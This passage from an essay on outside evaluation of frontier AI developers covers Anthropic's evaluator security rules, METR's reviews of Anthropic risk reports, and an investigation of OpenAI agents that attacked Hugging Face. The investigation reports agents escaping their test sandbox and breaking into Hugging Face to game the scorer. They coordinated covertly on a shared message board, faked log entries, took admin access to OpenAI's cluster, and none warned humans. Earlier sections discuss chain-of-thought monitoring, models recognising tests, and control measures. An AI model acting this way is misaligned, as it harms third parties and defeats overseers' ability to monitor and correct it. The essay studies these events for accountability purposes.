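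Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. Its internal tests resumed after a brief pause, while The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the pause in outside testing at roughly a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

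- By default, the tests run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator confirms this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it gets out.
- The evaluator checks that each task has a solution, because a model that faces an impossible task often looks for one elsewhere.
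- The instructions state which systems and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run, stops it if the model crosses them, and alerts a person.

Similar accidents can happen without outside evaluators. OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment. Anthropic found configuration mistakes in its own environments, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. In October, Anthropic disconnected its evaluations from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an accident in a test where it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

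These cases don't show whether outside evaluators are more accident-prone than companies, because Anthropic's July figures do not separate runs in partners' environments from runs in its own, and all four incidents in its assessment involved one partner. Each additional evaluator with its own test environment does give the company one more place to secure, which is a reason to inspect that environment, or supply one, before the tests begin.

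### When security becomes a reason to refuse

Hurel and colleagues think that perceived security risks may be a major obstacle to outside evaluation, but some of the controls they recommend could hinder it too. They suggest that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries. This might expose a thief, but it would also show a dishonest company which answers to falsify. They recommend clauses requiring evaluators to destroy data. Such a clause, like the one in the pymetrics contract, could leave auditors unable to recheck a disputed finding. The company and the auditor could instead leave a sealed copy of the data with a neutral party until the time for disputes has passed.

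Anthropic's pause on outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking skills seems more like an attempt to fix a problem than an excuse to keep outsiders out. The pause ended, the company told evaluators what they had to do, and it says it follows the same practices itself. For several weeks, though, its own staff could run these tests while outsiders could not. If a company releases a model during such a gap, it should say that no outsider has tested those skills.

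The new practices also leave Anthropic some discretion. Some tests are realistic only if the model can use the internet. For these, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether the two can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic may have good reasons to refuse a test, but the final report should then describe the proposed test and explain why it did not take place, as with any other scope limitation.

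METR did not lose its access because of its two incidents. About six weeks after METR disclosed them, Anthropic gave it access close to an employee's, on the company's own equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives secrecy as a reason for the arrangement. Because the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

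Smaller auditors may find the security requirements harder to meet. METR could hire a head of security and pay consultants, but a university team like the one that audited pymetrics probably could not, especially if every company set different requirements. Hurel and colleagues propose joint standards, which would at least let an auditor prepare once for several clients. A company could also spare small auditors most of the expense by supplying the secure environment itself, but it could then watch them work.

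## On what terms do frontier AI developers admit outside evaluators?

METR ran its early tests of frontier models under secrecy agreements and without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and that its future role would depend partly on whether frontier AI developers gave it that access. The terms later loosened, and by late 2026 METR had six people working inside Anthropic, but the terms still vary from project to project.

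| Arrangement | What the company opened | What it could remove | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before release, on terms it described in November 2025 | Early versions of models, for some testers with weaker safeguards or the model's raw reasoning | Confidential information, including what testers learned from unreleased models | OpenAI, by written approval |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 | Unredacted reports; in most cases written answers and other internal material | Confidential information | Anthropic reviewed the text first, and could veto at least two of the reviews |
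| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | The best internal models of four companies, with raw reasoning, and facts about how they used and monitored AI | Any non-public information about itself | METR |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, August to November 2026 | Internal data, documents, tools and staff | Any non-public information, though METR could say so | METR |

### The first review of a risk report

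In a risk report, a developer explains why it thinks the danger from its models is acceptably low. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic wrote its first one, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly as practice for duties that its own safety policy might later impose. The report covered sabotage, such as a model spoiling safety research or hiding flaws in code. An internal team and METR each reviewed it.

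METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave its reviewers. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the risk report and the cuts it planned for the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also received the draft review by Anthropic's internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

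METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability. Another concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave out its real motives, and monitoring would then miss them.

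Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the reviews' best example of what questioning can add, because a reviewer with only the finished document would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

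METR still relied on Anthropic to investigate itself. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model. To check Anthropic's ten answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one person by the time the review came out. That employee's account broadly agreed with the company's, but one interview is weak evidence for answers covering several teams' work.

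The exchange changed both documents. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining concern was that Opus 4 might reason about bad aims almost instinctively, without writing anything down, and might recognise a test without saying so. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, so the argument would be weaker for a more capable model.

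### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR judged them by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts were reasonable given both the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing.
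- Materiality: whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts in the 2025 report were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR found that only one group affected its assessment: figures on how much more computing Opus 4 had required than an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep these secret but asked for a summary. Readers of the published report therefore learn that METR saw an estimate of the increase in computing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

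METR used the same criteria in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's own operational security. METR also said that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of this changed METR's conclusions, but companies that expect such checks have a reason to label their redactions carefully.

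The criteria apply only to text that the company drafted for its report and then removed. In the 2026 review, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether any of those answers belonged in the public report. One question was about a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at hiding, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR disclosed this exchange in its review.

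### Where METR found the evidence weak

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do advanced work on its own was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

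The five people who gave the worrying answer may simply have misunderstood the question. But METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and Anthropic had not described it in enough detail to tell. METR recommended that Anthropic replace the survey with more rigorous tests and expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10 per cent of activity to nearly all of it.

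METR was uncertain about another claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before the release would not have had that evidence.

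Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. This time METR (2026) published both versions of its review, so readers can see which faults Anthropic fixed in response. METR published both versions again in May, for its critical review of Anthropic's writing on automating AI research. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's public revision differed from what METR expected in a way that affected METR's opinion. Without such a promise, a company could show the reviewer a cautious draft and then publish one with stronger claims.

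Anthropic had final say over publication in at least some of these reviews. In 2025, a confidentiality agreement let it read METR's text before publication. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes. In March 2026, Anthropic could block publication of the entire review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions. Anthropic did let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published.

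Anthropic still had the veto in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's accounts therefore contain no sign that Anthropic used the veto to soften a finding, but they cannot show whether reviewers who know about the veto write more cautiously from the start.

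### The Frontier Risk Report

In all these reviews, METR started from an argument Anthropic had made. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and METR judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claims about each. A reviewer can still notice a gap in the developer's argument. For example, METR objected that Anthropic's relied on an unstated assumption that no other big developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards.

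An evaluator who builds an independent case, by contrast, chooses the question and decides what evidence would settle it. METR did this in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, using its own tests, published research, and non-public information about each company's models, safeguards and pace of progress. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to stop.

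None of the four companies had to make an argument first. METR also assessed the companies rather than a particular product, so it did not have to wait for a release. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

The agreements divided control over publication into steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask METR to anonymise them.
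3. METR wrote the joint report, which the companies had no right to approve.
4. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, says its work included negotiating the agreements. These gave the companies control over facts but not conclusions. This left METR more independent than a veto would have, although a company can still weaken a conclusion by withholding the most vivid evidence for it. METR says some "interesting pieces of color" were lost this way.

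Each redaction was marked in Anthropic's 2025 report, but in the joint report METR mentioned one only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. This probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to take part, but a customer choosing between them, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, would have wanted that comparison.

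### Working inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access". It had promised stronger outside assessment the month before and had signed a White House accord that included a similar pledge. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

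Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It requires them to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess. It has engaged SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture.

An evaluator with this kind of access, who can search the company's documents and talk to staff over several weeks, may find a problem that nobody thought to mention. In 2025, by contrast, METR had to know what to ask for, and it got useful information about the chain of thought because it thought to ask. According to METR's *Updates*, its staff have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents.

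The first big project under this closer access, begun before the announcement, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

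METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of this index, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These figures show some acceleration but leave its size uncertain, so the internal evidence mattered a good deal.

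On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had said on the subject in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, both of which METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested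 that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it made an uncertain estimate near the threshold sound like a finding that Anthropic had not reached it. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out, and METR was free to do so.

### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the assessment, more than coverage of the October announcement had led readers to expect. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reported that METR could publish freely except for sensitive information, and EconoTimes also described a power to redact certain sensitive findings. METR, however, says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. Since what an evaluator learns from employee-like access is non-public, the company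 could redact nearly all of it if it chose to.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR says that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

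That uncertainty makes the secrecy more harmful. Other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, but they cannot do so without seeing it. Little would be lost if the evidence were clear and a trustworthy witness reported it.

In late November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

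Publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying, which is a serious reason to withhold them. But this is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to others in confidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making any of the material public.

METR saw more and could write more freely than in 2025, but readers could check less of what it relied on. In the first review, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had mostly written for the public, so little had to be removed from the review. An independent assessment based on internal data depends much more on facts the company never meant to publish.

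### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders, apart from the government institutes it works with.

In independent evaluations, testers apply their own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, outside teams tested abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. Teams testing biological and hacking skills received the model both with and without some of its safeguards, and several other organisations could read its raw chain of thought. These testers produce their own evidence, but they do not necessarily make a complete argument about risk. Readers learn little about how well OpenAI would notice GPT-5 misbehaving from a measurement of how long a task it can complete.

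In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks and fill in surveys. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of biology experts work through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This method draws on practical knowledge that a fixed set of questions would miss, but the experts estimated the benefit to novices without observing any.

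OpenAI uses methodology review where outsiders cannot realistically repeat an experiment. Its example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to make public. After release, anyone could train the model further for harmful purposes, so OpenAI first did this itself to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skills for such training. OpenAI therefore spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its method and records of test runs, and collected their recommendations.

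The reviewers' comments changed the final training process. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge whether it ignored a serious one. In a methodology review, as in METR's work with Anthropic's risk reports, the outsider tests the developer's reasoning. Reviewers can show that an experiment was too weak to find the worst case, but they can't show that the developer ran it as described unless they also get the records and some way to check them.

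OpenAI kept more control over publication than Anthropic did in October 2026. It says it reviews and approves outside testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a much broader ground for objection than confidentiality, because a company and its evaluator may disagree about whether a criticism is accurate. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on an earlier model were published after such a review.

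OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. One clause treats everything a tester creates or discovers using an unreleased model as confidential, and a model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the proposed publication date. If a tester found in March that an early model lies about its work, and OpenAI canceled the model in April, the tester could not publish the finding without written permission, even though it might be a useful warning to other developers. A looser excerpt exempts academic work based on a publicly available version and lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets.

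OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline the money, and that payment never depends on the result. Three months after publishing these terms, it joined the Frontier Risk Report on looser terms.

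## What did the outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about consent?

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many of its tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

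A week later METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. On 29 July it agreed terms with OpenAI for a much smaller investigation than the full one it had described.

### The terms

The terms are public because OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could outline them. They appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

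- Time: the plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. This grew to six days over three visits, the last of them on 15 and 16 August.
- Questions: there were seven. They asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one.
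- Dates: OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.
- Data: the team received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.
- Models: the team could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It could not query the internal research model behind the other 95 per cent.
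- Money: METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.
- Publication: apart from the outline of the terms, OpenAI could remove any non-public information.

### What the transcripts revealed

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack from its own records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. But a victim's logs do not contain the attacker's reasoning, and the first public explanation was that the agents' goal had been to steal the test's solutions.

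Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents had instead attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

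This finding is not clear-cut. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The correction still matters in practice, because a company that believed the first explanation might lock up its answer keys, which would not have stopped agents that already had the answers.

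The transcripts also contained things that no outsider could have looked for. At least 96 of them included faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples the team found were small trials. The team also searched for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening. It found between three and six, and none of them gave that warning.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which helped them understand the files. They asked, among other things, how the company had put the datasets together, and this proved to be the most important question.

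### How the second and third visits filled the gaps

The team began with an incomplete copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. The team said in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete its data were.

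OpenAI invited the investigators back. Before the second visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but said they were willing to go ahead with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, the team measured how much of the activity was missing from its transcripts. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. That sample was small, but OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

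OpenAI then offered a third visit and almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of particular steps in the break-in. This time it simply searched for any agent that had used the main message board during the test. The team repeated its check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. The team estimated that it now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The rest was missing mostly because some transcripts broke off early or had lost sections when the agents' computers reset.

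The check works because it compares two sources that OpenAI had extracted separately. It would not reveal an agent that read the board but never wrote on it, or messages missing from OpenAI's copy. Other auditors could use the same method wherever a company holds two records of the same events, such as a list of safety complaints and staff emails about those complaints.

In Dwarkesh's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview published after the report, Cotra said the whole story made sense after the third visit. Until then, the investigators had seen agents issuing orders and vetoes but could not tell whether these had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to those that carried it out. They also discovered the faked entries.

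If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, the public would have received an honest but much poorer report. Although the agreement did not entitle them to better data, they got it because they asked, showed how much was missing and were prepared to say so in print, and because OpenAI was willing to provide it. OpenAI twice allowed more time and supplied more data, but the seven questions stayed the same.

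### Relying on OpenAI's model to read the evidence

Semafor compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. Three investigators could not read that much in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and then checked what they could. They warned that relying on the model could weaken the investigation, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

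GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had described the change as something harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

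GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could confirm their finding about the faked entries by reading examples. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker because it depends on how reliable the search was.

The speed of the investigation also depended on OpenAI. The company's safety filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the team a version of its model without them. OpenAI also raised the amount of text the investigators could process per minute tenfold between the first visit and the third. A less willing company could have severely slowed the work without formally refusing anything. In future investigations, one safeguard would be to have another developer's openly available model reread a sample of the transcripts on the company's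 own machines. This would keep the material inside the company and let investigators see where the two models disagreed.

### What the terms ruled out

The investigators could describe what the agents did and how they reasoned, but the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why the agents followed one another's orders so readily, but the investigators could not pursue it.

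The dates OpenAI chose also left out a lot of earlier activity. OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the team saw only one transcript from before 7 July, which OpenAI supplied on request. The agent in that transcript had already come across other agents helping one another on a board. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the starting date because a model first gained administrator control of the software store then, but checking this was also out of scope.

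The end date is easier to defend. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support this, so it was a natural place for an investigation of that attack to stop. But the agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had gained full administrative access to one of its research clusters. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, thought this was the most worrying part of the incident, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

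The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix them. The two reports came out on the same day. OpenAI had read the outside investigators' drafts and used their work in its own report, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Forlini reports that OpenAI had improved its monitoring and was strengthening the isolation of models during tests. The investigators could not assess these measures, which are meant to prevent a repeat.

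### What METR had asked for

According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed in July that companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The table compares the access METR requested with what the team received.

| METR's request in July | What the team received in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly as an analyst; no use of the main model |
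| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July; one from before then |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI-assisted searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| For a deeper investigation, retraining with parts of the training data removed | None |
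| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, plus time for writing |

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would quickly establish the basic facts, and this one fits that description. It nearly met the requests for transcripts and interviews, but it met none of the requests that would have let outsiders establish causes, which requires experiments or examining the training.

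Lack of access to the model limited the investigators most. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, and it does not seem to have been aimed at the investigators. But it prevented them from fully answering even the question that OpenAI had added. They could say that impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. To learn whether the tasks' focus on hacking also mattered, they would have had to give the same model impossible tasks of other kinds. Cotra told Dwarkesh that such a model is scientifically valuable, and that OpenAI and ideally outside researchers should be able to test it under much tighter security.

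### How to read the redaction statement

On its first page, the report has a one-sentence statement saying that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the investigators' conclusions. To understand what this promises, it helps to separate three kinds of redaction:

- Some redactions are marked. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on wording to show that something was missing, such as a note that OpenAI had removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.
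- Others may be unmarked but unimportant. The statement allows for these, so readers cannot assume that the marked gaps are the only ones.
- An unmarked redaction could also be important, if the two sides failed to agree on how to describe it. The statement says that there were none of these. Had there been any, it would have warned readers that something significant was missing, even if it could not say what.

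With the statement, investigators can warn readers without revealing a secret, and a company gains much less from an unexplained cut. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. The statement also covers only the conclusions the investigators were allowed to reach. A fact about the model's training might matter a great deal to someone asking why the agents behaved as they did, but the investigators were not answering that question.

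Many of the marked redactions concern quantities, such as the length of the transcripts or how much computing the agents had left. OpenAI also let the investigators quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning directly. The private version of the report had more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers can still follow the argument, but they have less of the original wording to check the investigators' interpretation against.

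### The effect of wanting to be invited back

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. They say this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and Wijk and colleagues changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

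They deserve credit for the admission, but it is hard for readers to use because they cannot tell which passages were affected or how different the report would otherwise have been. OpenAI gave feedback four times between 2 and 24 August, and the report also changed a great deal in that period because of new data. Publishing the earlier drafts with secrets removed, as METR did with the first version of its Opus 4.6 review, would help readers distinguish changes prompted by feedback from those prompted by new data.

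The outside investigation does not seem to have held back much in its published report. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) found the report far more alarming than OpenAI's own, which it considered disappointing and short on self-reflection, particularly about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI let the investigators publish deeply embarrassing details, including that its agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its redaction right to hide everything unflattering. It is weaker evidence about the subjects that OpenAI had kept out of the agreement from the start.

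### Was it independent?

Critics objected to the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions, and supplied the data and computing power. It could also redact material and decline to invite METR again. Some argued that OpenAI could now claim credit for openness without facing real scrutiny, and that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent.

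The investigators' best defence of the title is that they described these terms in detail, so nobody has to take it at face value. OpenAI did not pay them or write their conclusions, and when they complained about the data, it supplied more. The word "independent" fairly describes who did the analysis, but it is much less accurate about who decided what to analyse. A title that named the seven days in July would have been harder to misread, especially for people who saw only the headlines.

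Others argued that once the team knew agents had been cooperating on message boards before the main period began, it should have insisted on seeing the earlier transcripts and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. OpenAI had already announced that METR would assess the incident, so a withdrawal would have been embarrassing. An accountant whose audit was severely restricted might have had to resign.

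But the investigators were answering seven limited questions, not judging OpenAI's safety in general, and the restrictions did not stop them from answering most of them. If they had left after the first visit, the public would probably not have learned about the faked records or the real motive for the attack, at least not from anyone outside OpenAI. Staying was the better choice, though they might have used their position to press for an eighth question, about the events of 13 to 19 July.

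Patel made a related criticism in his interview with Cotra for Dwarkesh, saying that METR had come in only after a very public incident and had then examined "not the most alarming part" of it. He also doubted that the public would have heard about the incident if the agents had not broken into another company. Cotra agreed that the industry has no standard or compulsory process for tracking and reporting such incidents, and described METR's assessments as contracts with companies that want them. Hugging Face noticed and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident private. When agents damage only their developer's own systems, no outside victim can report it, and the developer can decide whether to disclose it.

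## Can an auditor be independent when the company pays it and controls its access?

The dispute over the Hugging Face investigation was hard to settle because independence has several parts, and an auditor can have some without the others. Five questions cover most of them:

- Selection: who chose the auditor, and could the company pick a different one after a harsh report?
- Payment: who pays, in money or in kind, and does any present or future income depend on the findings?
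- Access: who can end it, how quickly, and for what reasons?
- Editing: who can change, cut or block the report?
- Ties: do the auditors own shares in the company, do other business with it, hope to work there, or have close friends there?

Readers can often answer these questions from a contract or a disclosure, but they can't see whether an auditor felt free to be harsh. An audit can look independent by some of the answers and not by others. For example, pymetrics chose and paid its auditors but had little control over their report. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it and can redact what it writes.

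### The Gujarat experiment

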